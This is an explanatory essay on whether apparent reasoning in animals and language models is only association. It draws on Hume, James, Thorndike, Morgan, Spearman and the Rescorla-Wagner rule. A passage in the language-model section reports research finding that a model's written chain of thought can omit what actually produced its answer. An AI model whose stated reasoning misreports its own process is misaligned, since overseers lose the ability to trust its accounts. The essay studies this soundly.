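# Whether apparent reasoning is only mechanical association, in animals and in machines

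## What is in question when an animal or a machine appears to reason?

Every evening at sunset, a dog on a dairy farm goes out to the pasture without being told, rounds up the cows and brings them to the barn. It behaves as if it had drawn a conclusion about the hour and the cows, but a habit could produce the same behaviour. Philosophers since John Locke and David Hume, and later psychologists, have argued over how much apparent thinking is only *association*, the tendency of one thing to call up another because the two went together in the past. The argument now extends to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems answer questions that a person would have to think about, and they often write out steps of reasoning as they do so.

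The dog with the cows is invented, but real dogs do similar things. A note in The Spectator (1928) described an Old English sheepdog that herded a farm's mother hens and their chicks to their coops every evening at sunset, and chased off any hen without chicks that tried to join them. The writer credited the dog with "a fine intelligence or gift of perception". That may be right, but a dog can also learn by repetition to treat hens with chicks differently from hens without.

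### Two explanations of the same act

Suppose first that the dog with the cows reasons. It sees that the sun is setting, knows that the cows are due home at sunset, and concludes that they are due home now. It goes to the pasture because of that conclusion.

Now suppose dusk simply sets off a routine. The farmer took the dog out evening after evening and praised it when the cows came in, and by now the fading light is enough to send it off. The dog never has to think about when the cows are due. It is still association if dusk makes the dog expect the cows, perhaps by calling up an image of them coming through the gate, and that expectation gets it moving. William James described the same pattern with a dinner bell in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Dinner has followed the bell so often that the sound makes the hearer anticipate the meal and take steps to meet it. James thought this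 happened in people and animals alike.

A dog that goes out for the cows every evening at dusk may be reasoning from what it knows about them or following a fixed routine, and on an ordinary evening both explanations predict the same behavior. Their predictions could differ if the farmer brought the cows in at noon because of a storm. A dog that reasons about the cows would have no reason to look for them at dusk, while a dog following a routine would still go out to the empty field. But staying put would not be decisive evidence of reasoning, since the dog may stay only because seeing cows in the barn has never been followed by a run to the pasture. Someone who favors habit can usually explain the behavior by adding another learned association.

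James used association to explain a celebrated case of apparent reasoning. Arctic sledge dogs scatter when the ice under them begins to crack, as though they understood that spreading the load would save them. James supposed instead that the dogs had got wet after earlier crackings and had noticed that the noise began when they huddled together and stopped when they moved apart. The sound would then bring back the whole experience, including the scattering. He proposed testing whether the most intelligent dogs would scatter when placed on ice together for the first time. He thought people from the tropics might, because they could see that massed weight puts the strain in one place. But he never ran the test. He relied on a traveller's story that Darwin had passed on, and supplied a plausible history for the dogs himself. His account shows that association could explain the scattering, but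 leaves open whether it was the actual cause.

### Association, inference and the grasp of a relation

An association is a link, formed by past experience, through which one mental state or stimulus brings on another, or a response. For example, someone hears "salt" and thinks of pepper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes this link as purely causal. The thought of salt causes the thought of pepper without involving any claim about either, so argument can't change the association. Even a person who would gain $50,000 by not associating the two will go on associating them.

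Inference means moving from premises to a conclusion because the premises support it. Blaisdell (2018) gives a standard example in *Rationality*. If all swans are white, and someone tells you that there is a swan in the pond, you can deduce that it is white even if you have never seen the pond or the swan. You reach this conclusion from the content of the two premises taken together, and you would have to give it up if you learned that some swans are black.

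The same run of experience can leave either of these behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child whose father always makes dinner as soon as he comes home. The child may end up with a bare link, so that father's arrival brings dinner to mind. Or the child may come to believe that *if* father is home, dinner will come soon. On most days nobody could tell which. But tell the child that father is ill tonight and will not be cooking, and the child with the belief can revise it on the spot, while the child with the bare link goes on thinking of dinner when the door opens. So the farmer's method of training settles less than one might expect. Months of repetition could have given the dog a link between dusk and cows, or it could have given the dog something closer to a belief that the cows come home when the sun sets. (Whether an animal without language can hold a belief of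 that form is itself in dispute.)

To grasp a relation is to represent how two things are related in a form that one can apply to new things. The psychologist Charles Spearman (1923) illustrated this in *The Nature of 'Intelligence' and the Principles of Cognition* with two questions. One asks for the opposite of "good", and the other asks for whatever "good" brings to mind. The ideas of good and of opposite determine the answer to the first question, while the answer to the second could be almost anything, depending on what the person has met before and how recently. Someone who grasps the relation can also apply it to unfamiliar material. For example, a person who has just learned the word "glabrous", which means hairless, can immediately say that its opposite is hairy.

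Spearman thought that using a relation can take a mind beyond its past experience, which recall can never do. Given a point on a map and the instruction to go a certain distance in a certain direction, a person can think of a place that nobody has ever noticed. He also reported that people find an easy opposite faster than they produce a free association, and that skill at finding opposites correlates with estimates of general intelligence, while recall hardly does.

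Spearman conceded a difficulty, though, that affects every case in this field. A person asked for the opposite of "good" might think of "bad" because they understood "opposite", or because the two words have often occurred together. Spearman wrote that if the answer may have been in the person's mind before, hardly anything except some subtle evidence of introspection shows how much of it came from recall and how much from the relation. A dog cannot give introspective evidence. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, so the answer to any common question may well have been in it.

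C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of the experimental study of animal minds, distinguished between acting on relations and perceiving them. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* he considered a pup that had learned by experience how best to deal with a stick. The pup's success depended on relations between things, but Morgan saw no need to suppose that it "perceived the relations as such". They were implicit in what the pup did. He was applying his canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher faculty where a lower one explains the behaviour. Elsewhere in the book he cited Hobhouse, a less sceptical observer who had tested a dog and an elephant, among other animals. Hobhouse reported that none of them, except possibly the monkeys now and again, showed any understanding of how or why an action worked. They knew only that doing it got the result. Hobhouse's report is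 evidence about particular animals, whereas the canon is a rule for choosing between explanations, so applying it to the pup adds nothing to what Morgan saw the pup do.

### What it does, how it does it, and whether it has a reason

People who ask whether the dog reasons tend to run three questions together.

- What is the behaviour? When does the dog set out, does it go on cloudy evenings, what does it do if a cow is missing?
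- What process produces the behaviour?
- Does that process give the dog a reason for its conclusion, something the dog itself goes on in thinking that the cows are due?

Patient watching can answer the question about behaviour but not, by itself, the question about process. James gave an example from a winter railway journey. Before the train left, the stove was filling his carriage with smoke, and a passenger asked the brakeman to stop it. The brakeman said the smoke would stop as soon as the train moved. Asked why, he replied, "It always does." A passenger with no experience of that stove could have made the same prediction by attending to one detail, the smoke leaving the mouth of the pipe, and recalling that a fluid leaves a pipe faster when another fluid streams across the opening, as air does when the train moves. Both predictions are correct, but the brakeman has connected two whole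 events by habit, while the passenger has connected them through a feature that explains why they go together.

The problem remains in the laboratory, even though experimenters control what the animal has encountered before. Allen (2006) discusses a design in which an animal learns from rewards to pick A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D together. Picking B seems to show that the animal has put the items in order, and Dusek and Eichenbaum had called this choice unambiguous evidence of inference. Allen disagrees. B and D were rewarded equally often in training, but B had sometimes appeared alongside A, which was always rewarded, and the animal may have come to value B more because of that association. It could then prefer B without any idea of an order.

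The process that produces a conclusion does not by itself settle whether the agent has a reason for it. The fact that the smoke has always stopped is decent evidence that it will stop this time. If the brakeman relies on that fact, he has a reason, even if it is a poorer one than the passenger's. If habit produces the expectation and the words "it always does" only come to him afterward, a good reason is available but he is not using it. A pocket calculator moves from inputs to the correct output by rules that depend on the inputs' form, which is close to how one leading theory of mind defines inference, but few people would say the calculator has a reason for believing the total. To supply what is missing, some philosophers require that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason.

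The process behind a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may reason through an argument at first, then repeat it so often that the premises simply call the conclusion to mind. A new farmhand, for example, may reason in his first week that the cows must be in before the evening milking, but by August he walks out at dusk from habit, thinking about something else. Unlike the dog, he can still give the reason if asked, and he could probably go back to using it if the milking moved to another hour.

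### Language models and their stated reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths. Given a passage cut into pieces (words or parts of words), the network computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Training starts from a vast body of written text. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the connection strengths to make that piece slightly more probable.

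A model with only this training continues text and answers questions unreliably. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They also train many recent models on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and strengthen whatever tended to produce correct solutions.

Networks of weighted connections are the best-known candidate for an associative mechanism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a network can also implement a classical computer program, which works through a problem by rule. Describing the model's parts and training task therefore doesn't settle what process it uses, just as the farmer's training didn't settle it for the dog.

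Unlike the dog, the model can write out steps that appear to explain its behaviour. Asked when milking will end if it starts at 8.40 and takes fifty minutes, it may write that twenty minutes bring the time to 9.00, that the remaining thirty bring it to 9.30, and that the answer is 9.30. Such steps, written before or with an answer, are the model's stated reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. The model generates them piece by piece, like all its text, and they become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, so they may help produce it. But the network might have reached 9.30 from a near-identical problem in its training text, or because the question hinted at the answer, and might have written the arithmetic only because similar lines usually come before such answers. Stated reasoning is *faithful* when it correctly reports what produced the answer, and experimenters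 have found cases in which it leaves out something that demonstrably influenced the answer.

The observer supplied the argument about the sun and the cows, so the dog cannot have misreported anything. The model produces its own argument, which gives an investigator more to work with but also a new way to be misled. Whether the model reasons and whether its account is true are separate questions, because it might infer the answer one way and describe another.

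A person can also give a sound explanation of why something works that doesn't describe how they came to do it. James owned a lamp whose flame shook unless he raised the collar under the chimney by about a sixteenth of an inch. He found the remedy by accident and kept the collar up with a small wedge. If he had studied pneumatics afterwards, he could have correctly explained why the wedge worked, but not how he came to put it there. Similarly, two lines of arithmetic above "9.30" can be correct even if they weren't used to reach that answer, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal whether they were.

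## How can association produce behaviour that looks like reasoning?

The theory of association explains learning by a few simple processes, none of which involves drawing a conclusion. Together, they can still lead a dog to fetch the cows at dusk or open a gate for another dog. Someone who didn't see the dog learn the behaviour may well take it for reasoning.

### How associations form and combine

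David Hume thought that ideas become linked when the experiences behind them were close together in time or space, resembled each other, or were cause and effect. Psychologists call closeness in time or space *contiguity*, and Ivan Pavlov built his experiments on it. Meat powder makes a dog salivate without any training. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Pavlov repeatedly paired the meat with a neutral signal, such as a bell, until the bell alone made the dog salivate. On the farm, the fading light would correspond to the bell and the cows' arrival to the meat.

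A link formed with one thing can also spread to things that resemble it, though not always easily. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, described in *Lectures on Human and Animal Psychology* how he taught his poodle to shut a door in his study. He stood the dog against the open door and gave the command until it pushed the door by itself. When he asked for the trick at another door in the same room, the dog looked at him in astonishment and did nothing. After considerable trouble, it learned to shut that door too, and then obeyed at any door much like those two.

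Wundt attributed this to similarity. He didn't think the poodle had formed a concept of a door, and its behaviour with a door that opened the other way supported him. When told to shut it, the dog gave its usual push, which opened the door, and it kept doing this however often Wundt repeated the command. He then let the dog out several times and made it shut the door from the far side. After that, when it couldn't close the door from inside, it would go out, close it from there, and scratch to come back in.

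Pavlov's procedure attaches a response that the animal already makes to a new signal, so it can't explain how an animal acquires a new act. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike explained this with the *law of effect*. An animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in the same situation if the act brings satisfaction, and less likely if it brings discomfort. The farm dog may once have circled behind a cow out of excitement. When the cow moved and the farmer praised the dog, the dog became more likely to circle the next time.

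Several such acts can form a chain, in which the result of one act is the signal for the next. The dog goes to the pasture in response to dusk, circles the cows when it sees them, and follows the herd when it moves. The sequence has a clear purpose, but the dog can carry it out without a plan. Wundt gave a similar account of practised movements, in which the excitation behind each step triggers the next.

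The farmer's praise comes only at the end of the chain, so the early steps have no reward of their own. Simpler associative theories had no good explanation of how these steps are learned. Later theories let a signal that has often come before a reward act as a reward itself. In *temporal-difference learning*, a method from computer science, the learner compares its estimate of how promising the present situation is with its estimate a moment later, and corrects the earlier one. Over many evenings, the value of the praise would pass back to the moving herd, then to the first sight of the cows, then to the path.

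### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the growth of an association into a formula:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is associative strength, a number for how strongly a signal leads the animal to expect an outcome, and ΔV is the change in that number after one experience. The learning rate, αβ, combines how noticeable the signal is with how effective the outcome is. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the total expectation from all the signals present. So the animal learns in proportion to its error, the gap between what happened and what it expected.

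Suppose the farm dog starts with no expectation about dusk, and the outcome is the cows coming in. The combined rate is 0.3 and the maximum is 1.

| Evening | Expectation before | Gap | Gain | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

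The dog learns most on the first evening, when the cows surprise it most, and has little left to learn by the fifth. The numbers describe only the dog's expectation. Explaining why it leaves the barn also requires the law of effect, or an assumption about how strong an expectation must be before the animal acts on it.

Now suppose the farmer sells the herd. The cows no longer come at dusk, so the gap on the first evening without them is 0 − 0.83, and the strength falls by 0.25 to 0.58. Over the next four evenings it falls to 0.41, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.14. This decline is called extinction, and it makes the dog look as if it has realised that the cows are gone.

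The formula treats extinction as the reverse of learning, which may be wrong. Associations sometimes return after seeming to disappear, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether extinction breaks the old link or leaves it intact under a newer one. If the old link survives, a dog that had stopped going out might start again even with no new herd to fetch.

The rule's best-known success is *blocking*. Suppose dusk has already reached its full strength of 1 when the farmer starts blowing a whistle every evening at dusk. The cows come in as expected, so the gap is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the whistle gains no strength, no matter how many evenings he blows it. If he introduces the whistle after only five evenings, a gap of 0.17 remains. With equal learning rates, the whistle and the dusk each gain half of it, so the whistle's strength never gets much above 0.08.

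Experimenters have found the same thing in rats. Rats that have learned that a light predicts a shock are then given a sound along with the light and the shock. When tested later with the sound alone, they show no sign of having learned that it predicts anything. Contiguity alone can't explain this, because the sound always came with the shock. In another experiment, Rescorla gave rats shocks both during a tone and without it, and they came to associate the shocks with the place, not the tone. Under the formula, the rats already expected shocks in that place because it was present at every shock.

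The rat appears to ignore the sound because it adds nothing, much as a detective who had explained a burglary might ignore a further clue. The formula produces this result by subtraction, but a rat that weighed the evidence would also ignore the sound, so blocking fits both accounts. Some psychologists, among them Jan De Houwer, argue that all supposedly associative learning consists of forming and testing hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel object instead that adding error correction to the theory removes the simplicity that made association attractive. The theory's defenders call the correction a refinement. On either view, the associative mechanism that modern experiments compare with reasoning does more than count how often two things occurred together.

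### Dogs whose tricks had a history

The same few elements can explain the stories nineteenth-century writers told as proof of animal reason. James's account of the sledge dogs on cracking ice needs only contiguity and relief when the noise stops. He explained a terrier that fetched a sponge for a dirty boat in much the same way. But the driver may also shout or pull the team aside when the ice cracks, and the dogs could have learned from that.

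Wundt used association to explain behaviour in his poodle that looked like reasoning about the days of the week. The dog hated its Saturday bath, and on Saturdays it often slipped out early in the morning and stayed away until late evening. On Sundays it waited behind the front door for Wundt's brother, who usually visited then. Wundt thought that the dog recognised Saturday by the housecleaning, which reminded it of the bath, and that weeks of repetition had led it to associate bath day with the visit that followed. On his account, the dog did not work out that the brother would come because yesterday was bath day, but expected him just as it expected food when someone filled its dish.

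This is plausible for the bath. The visit is harder to explain this way, because a night separated it from the cleaning, and the simplest theories of association require events to be close together. Animals can sometimes learn across long delays, such as when a food makes them ill hours later. The dog may also have recognised signs on Sunday morning itself. Wundt knew his dog's routine well, but he had to infer what the dog had learned from it.

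James quotes Strümpell's story about two dogs, a small pet and a large watchdog, which Strümpell had heard from their owner. In this case, someone had seen the dogs learn the behaviour. Whenever the small dog was shut in the garden, it barked at the gate, and the large dog ran up on the other side and lifted the latch with its nose. A string also held the gate, so the small dog jumped up and bit through it. The large dog then pushed the gate open with its snout and the small one slipped out, as if they had divided the work of a rescue between them.

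The owner could account for each part.

- As a young dog, the large one had followed people into the garden by pushing its snout into the gap of the unlatched gate. After the owner began to latch the gate, it kept trying the same push, and once it happened to raise its nose higher than usual and knocked the latch up.
- It came when the small dog barked because the two hunted cats and mice together. If the small dog did not get out at once, the large one ran *into* the garden and nosed about, as though it had expected to find something there.
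- The owner added the string to stop all this, and for a while it worked. One day he left the small dog in the garden in the rain. It bit and jumped at the gate, caught the string in its teeth by chance, and broke it. From then on it bit the string whenever it wanted to leave.

The gate to the barn had the same kind of latch, a little higher but within easy reach. When the small dog was in the barn and barked, the large dog tried hard to open that gate but never pushed up the latch. The owner concluded that the large dog did not know what the latch did.

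Morgan was also watching, from a window above the garden, when his fox terrier Tony first opened an iron gate by accident. Tony ran up and down the low wall for three or four minutes, putting his head between the bars to look at the road. One of the gaps was under the latch, and he happened to lift it. He drew his head back and had started looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open. Tony later used to let himself out to the road by putting his head under the latch, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to open. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* reproduces a passage in which Morgan imagines that an observer might think Tony had reasoned that the latch held the gate, so lifting it would open the gate.

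After that, Morgan stopped opening the gate for Tony. According to *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Tony took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right gap. Morgan thought he learned slowly because looking at the road had so little to do with getting out to it.

Strümpell's and Morgan's cases are better evidence than the sledge dogs because somebody saw how the animals acquired the trick. A visitor who saw only the finished performance could not have known about the rain or the unlatched gate. Still, an animal that finds a trick by luck may understand it afterwards. A person might lean on a hidden lever by accident, see a door open, and grasp the connection at once. The evidence against understanding is that the large dog later failed at the barn, and Tony kept putting his head through the wrong gaps for weeks.

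Morgan also reports a case that the law of effect does not easily explain. One of his students watched a staghound that opened a yard door by scratching violently all over it until a paw struck the latch. The dog did this for about three years without getting better. If reward strengthens the successful movement, the dog should have learned to scratch closer to the latch. Perhaps the scratching hit the latch so quickly that a more exact stroke would have saved very little time.

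### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Owners only occasionally see how an animal's trick begins, but Thorndike's experiments, first published in 1898, let him see it every time. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) explains that he distrusted anecdotes because people report the dog that finds its way home but not the hundreds that get lost. He was also answering George Romanes, a naturalist who had collected accounts of cats opening latched doors. Romanes believed that such a cat had watched people use the latch and reasoned, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?"

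Thorndike put very hungry cats, one at a time, into wooden boxes about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with food in sight outside. Each box opened when the cat performed a particular action. He timed how long the cat took to escape, let it eat, and put it back for another trial. If it had not escaped after a set time, often ten or fifteen minutes, he took it out unfed. He used twelve cats, aged about three to nineteen months, none of which had encountered the mechanisms before.

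Most of the cats bit and clawed at everything, and tried to squeeze through the gaps, until some movement happened to open the door. On later trials they gradually stopped making the useless movements. In box A, where the cat had to pull a wire loop at the front, cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds on the next five trials. After 24 trials it was escaping in 6 or 7 seconds. It averaged 85 seconds over the first four trials and about 9 over the last twelve.

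Cats always learned to escape when the box opened with a loop, a wooden button, a simple lever, or a string inside or outside the box. Some cats failed to escape from other boxes.

| What opened the door | Cats tried | Cats that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clawing down a loop that hung outside the bars | 5 | 4 |
| Pressing a thumb latch and pushing the door | 8 | 5 |
| Pushing aside a hanging frame | 9 | 2 |
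| Pulling a loop, then knocking down a support | 5 | 2 |
| Three separate acts | 5 | 2 |

Thorndike tested Romanes's claim with a thumb latch. All eight cats pressed the latch at some point while struggling, and five got out. Three of those five learned to go for the latch as soon as they were in the box. So cats can open a latched door by accident and then learn to do it at will, without watching anyone. Romanes had inferred reasoning from the finished act, and Thorndike showed that this inference was unreliable.

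Thorndike wanted to prove the stronger claim that these cats could not reason at all. He argued that if a cat ever saw how a box worked, it should do the right thing at once on every later trial, and its escape times should drop suddenly and stay down. He found no such drop for any complicated act. Cat 1 escaped from the thumb-latch box six times, once in 50 seconds, but later failed to get out in an hour. Cat 6 escaped more than ten times and then also gave up. In boxes that required several acts, cats repeated acts they had already completed. Thorndike compared the falling escape times to "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain."

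One box had no mechanism for the cat to understand. Thorndike opened it whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, whenever it scratched itself. The cats learned this too, and began licking or scratching soon after he put them in. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with a movement or two of the tongue. This is good evidence that reward can establish an act even when the animal couldn't work out how the act leads to the result. It doesn't show that the cats learned to work a button on a door in the same way.

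The slow curves are weaker evidence against reasoning than Thorndike supposed. Escape time depends on a cat's skill with its paws as well as on what it knows, so a cat that understood the loop might still need practice to pull it quickly. A sudden drop in escape time doesn't require insight either. Thorndike said that a cat could learn a very simple act from one success, and some later associationists accept learning from a single experience more generally. Gallistel has argued that individual animals usually learn abruptly, and that the smooth curves in textbooks come from averaging animals that began to learn at different times. That criticism doesn't apply to cat 12's curve, which shows one animal's times. But if associative learning can be abrupt, the shape of a curve can't distinguish it from reasoning. If the cats had understood the box, it is harder to explain why some escaped repeatedly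 and then failed.

A more basic objection is that the boxes hid what the cat would have needed to see to work out how to escape. A person in a strange room with a loop hanging from the ceiling would also have to pull it to find out what it did. In one of Thorndike's boxes, the string from the loop ran through a hole and along the outside, where the cat could neither see nor reach it. A falling weight also opened many of the doors the moment the bolt came free, which would make the connection between the cat's action and the open door harder to follow.

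The objection doesn't apply equally to every box. In one, the string ran openly across the top, and a slight pull anywhere along it opened the door. In another, the door was held shut by a button that turned on a nail just above it. All six cats tested with the button managed to turn it, but Thorndike saw the same wild scramble there and no sign that any cat examined the door first. This answers the objection only in part, because seeing a string doesn't teach a cat what a bolt is, and a starving animal in a cramped box may be in no state to examine anything. Thorndike noticed that cat 13, an older and calmer animal, seemed to learn faster once it had started, which he attributed to closer attention. A fairer test would check whether calm animals that could see the whole mechanism did better than animals that could see only part of it.

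### Where association needs additions

The dogs and cats so far mostly repeated acts that had already worked, but a dog that Morgan discusses in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* tried something new. Almost every morning it had chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery and lost it in a drain at the end. One day it flushed the rabbit, ran straight to the drain, and caught the rabbit when it arrived. Morgan thought association was enough to explain this, since the sight of the rabbit would suggest the drain. Hobhouse replied, "The dog does not want to catch a drain, but a rabbit." He argued that the dog had to expect the rabbit *at* the drain, and soon, and then use that expectation to do something it had not done before. Morgan answered that he had meant this kind of expectation all along.

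The two men agreed on more than they seemed to, but Hobhouse had identified behaviour that the simple mechanism can't explain. Reward had never strengthened the dog's straight run to the drain, because the dog had never tried it. To explain the run, the theory has to let an animal choose an act by what it expects the act to lead to. Modern theories of learning from reward call this *model-based planning*. The learner uses what it knows about how one situation follows another to compare courses of action before taking one. A dog that does this is doing much more than the law of effect describes, even if everything it knows came from association.

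Relations are harder for association to explain. The Rescorla-Wagner rule assigns strength to particular signals, and a signal that has never accompanied the outcome starts at zero. Similarity can help when a new thing looks like an old one, as it helped Wundt's poodle with new doors. It doesn't help when the new case shares only a relation with the old one. The poodle met a version of this problem at the door that opened the other way, where the push was the same but its relation to closing the door had changed.

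A single number also leaves out what the relation is. A strength of 0.83 between dusk and the cows shows that dusk leads the dog to expect the cows, but not whether they come because of the dusk, an hour after it, or only in summer. Suppose a farmhand who knows when the cows come in hears that the farm's new goats come in an hour earlier. He can be at the gate in time on the first evening, even though he has never seen a goat come home. Under the rule, the light at that hour starts with no strength as a signal for goats and gains its first 0.30 only after they arrive.

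## What would grasping a relation add to association?

The farmhand who meets the goats on their first evening deals correctly with something he has never seen. James considered this ability the mark of reasoning. He thought association could only recall things that had occurred together before, so anyone who relied on it alone would be helpless in a really new situation. He also tried to explain how a reasoner deals with such a situation.

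### Finding the feature that matters

In James's explanation, S is the thing or situation in front of the reasoner, M is one attribute the reasoner picks out in it, and P is something that follows from M. A person thinking by association goes straight from S, taken whole, to whatever has accompanied it in the past. A reasoner notices that S is M, remembers that M is P, and concludes that S is P.

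In one of his examples, a shopper refuses a piece of cloth because it looks as if it would fade. She may well be right, but she is judging by the look of the whole cloth. Another shopper expects it to fade because she recognises a dye in it that she knows is chemically unstable. The dye is her M, and she would reach the same conclusion about a hat or a curtain containing it, even in a colour she had never seen before.

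James thought that finding M was usually harder than knowing what follows from it. Anything has countless attributes, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Paper is a writing surface to someone writing a letter and fuel to someone who needs a fire. Knowing what follows is easier because a single attribute has far fewer consequences than the whole thing. A door that won't open suggests many ideas, but noticing that it scrapes on the sill suggests lifting it. James was sure, though he gave no evidence from actual cats, that a cat which had learned to work a latch would be stuck if the latch went out of order, until some new accident taught it another movement.

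James's best-known test comes from a friend's terrier. The friend had taken the dog to his boat and found the boat full of dirt and water. The sponge was at the house, a third of a mile away. He made wiping gestures and told the dog to fetch the sponge, without much hope, since he had never trained it with either the boat or the sponge. The terrier trotted off and brought it back. James admired the dog for noticing what the sponge was for, but the sponge and the boat had been together before, so association could explain the errand. He would have called it reasoning if the dog had failed to find the sponge and brought a mop or a dipper instead, because it would then have picked out what these very different objects have in common, the capacity to take up water.

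James had also heard of a dog that seemed to do something similar. Its owner sent it to a lumber camp for a wedge. Half an hour later, someone found the dog tugging at the handle of an axe stuck deep in a stump. The wedge was missing. The man who told the story thought the dog had understood that both tools split wood. James thought it more likely that the dog was used to carrying the axe and had seized it in confusion, as a man might grab a sieve to carry water to a fire.

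He may have been right about the axe, but his explanation could also apply to a terrier that brought a mop, so one successful substitution is weak evidence either way. A better test would be to hide the sponge many times and set out a mop, a dry towel, a yellow brick and the dog's favourite stick. If the dog kept choosing things that soak up water, including things it had never carried, confusion would be hard to accept as the explanation.

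James did not think reasoning was entirely separate from association. He thought people usually notice the attribute M because the present case reminds them of others that share M but differ in most other ways. When they have several such cases in mind at once, the common attribute stands out. He believed animals hardly ever associate by similarity in this way, so a sunset makes a dog think of supper but never of the death of heroes. He allowed that a dog could pick out an attribute related to its own interests. One dog that always refused to dive for stones dived at once for its master's fish-basket, which nobody had trained it to carry. James thought it had recognised the basket as something of value to its master.

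### Responding to a relation and perceiving it

The feature that matters is often a relation, such as one thing being farther away than another. Spearman used the term *eduction* for drawing new knowledge out of given items, and described two forms. In the eduction of relations, a person is aware of two things and learns how they are related, as when a musician hears two notes and recognises that they are a fifth apart. In the eduction of correlates, a person has one thing and a relation and arrives at the other thing, as when the musician hears one note and sings the note a fifth above it. The relation can also come from an example. Spearman reported that musical people who hear two notes and then a third can easily imagine a fourth that is related to the third as the second is to the first.

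He used the same idea in an entrance examination for adults. In one question, they had to complete "warmth is to stove as sharpness is to ..." with *fireplace*, *tool*, *heat* or *cut*. Warmth is an attribute of a stove, as sharpness is of a tool, so the answer is *tool*. Some of the weaker candidates chose *cut*, which is related to sharpness in a different way. This kind of question is more informative than asking for the opposite of "good", because the strong association leads to the wrong answer.

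Mistakes can also help show whether someone is using a relation or only an association. When Spearman asked university students for opposites, they gave "careful" for "clumsy" and "cocksure" for "despondent". They are unlikely to have met those pairs often enough for one word to call up the other. More plausibly, they were using the relation but applied it badly.

Morgan's distinction between acting on a relation and perceiving it is clearer in another of his examples. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he imagined a dog looking at two similar objects, one nearer than the other. The dog springs differently at each, so its experience of them must differ. But it may only *sense* the change as it looks from one to the other. To *perceive the relation as such*, it would have to attend to the difference in distance itself. Morgan thought this would be of little use to a dog, which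 can already jump the right distance. It becomes useful to creatures that describe things to one another, because nobody can explain where to hold an unbalanced stick without thinking about where that place is on the stick. He would have accepted description as conclusive evidence that an animal perceived relations, though he allowed that some animals might perceive them without ever communicating them.

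Morgan tested this with his terrier Tony and a row of upright rails about six inches apart. Tony could get through the gaps easily, but when he carried a stick by the middle, its ends caught on the rails. He pushed, dropped the stick, came through without it, went back, and tried to drag it through by the middle. On the third day he was no better with a long stick, but he had found that he could run round through an open fence nearby, and he stopped trying the rails. Later Morgan gave him a stick with a crook that hooked on the rail. Tony tugged at it in nearly every possible way for half an hour and finally bit off the crook. A man who had been watching for two minutes remarked that the dog knew where the hitch was.

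Morgan had seen the other half hour, so his explanation by trial and error is much more convincing than the passer-by's. If Tony had perceived the relation between the stick's length and the gap's width, he should have gripped the stick by one end. His detour is weaker evidence, since a person who understood the problem perfectly might also prefer to walk round. And failing to see how a stick fits between rails doesn't show that a dog perceives no relations at all.

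### Changing the evening for the cow dog

Morgan urged people who had seen an animal do something clever to test the animal again with the circumstances slightly changed. The farmer could do this with the dog that fetches the cows at sunset.

Suppose first that the sky darkens at noon. If fading light alone triggers the routine, the dog should set off. But on ordinary evenings the fading light may always have come with another signal, such as the number of hours since the morning milking. If both are equally noticeable, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each a final strength of 0.5 instead of 1, so the dark sky alone should make the dog only half as expectant. A dog that knows the cows come home at sunset should stay put if it can tell a storm from a sunset. If it can't, it will go to the pasture too, having reasoned correctly from the false premise that the sun is setting. The dog's response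 to darkness at noon is therefore better evidence of what it takes for evening than of whether it reasons.

The farmer could learn more by bringing the cows in early, as on the day of the storm. The dog would watch them come in at three, stay in the house until dusk, and then be let out where it can't see, hear or smell the herd. If it stayed at home, someone who favours association could still reply that watching the cows come in had satisfied it for the day. To check that, the farmer could bring in only half the herd on another afternoon. If watching cows come in satisfies the dog, it should stay at home again, but if it keeps track of which cows are still out, it should go and fetch the rest.

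Finally, the farmer could move the cows to an unfamiliar field in the morning, again with the dog watching. At dusk, a dog following the old routine should head for the old pasture. It might still find the cows by scent, so the test is where it heads first. In James's terms, the important feature of a field is that the cows are in it, and a dog that has picked out that feature should head for the new field. But a dog using model-based planning would do the same, and philosophers disagree about whether that dog would have made an inference.

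### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2014) uses "inference" only for reasoning with beliefs. He argues that a person who infers must *take* the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. This requirement is called the *taking condition*. A farmhand might believe that the sun is setting and see that this is a reason to think the cows are due, yet believe they are due only because a bell has just rung. On Boghossian's account, he would not have inferred the conclusion from the sunset, because he took the premise to support the conclusion but did not draw it for that reason.

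The condition explains why people hold one another responsible for bad reasoning. Drawing a conclusion seems to be something a person does, whereas thinking of pepper on hearing "salt" just happens. The condition also allows for mistakes, since someone can take premises to support a conclusion that they don't in fact support.

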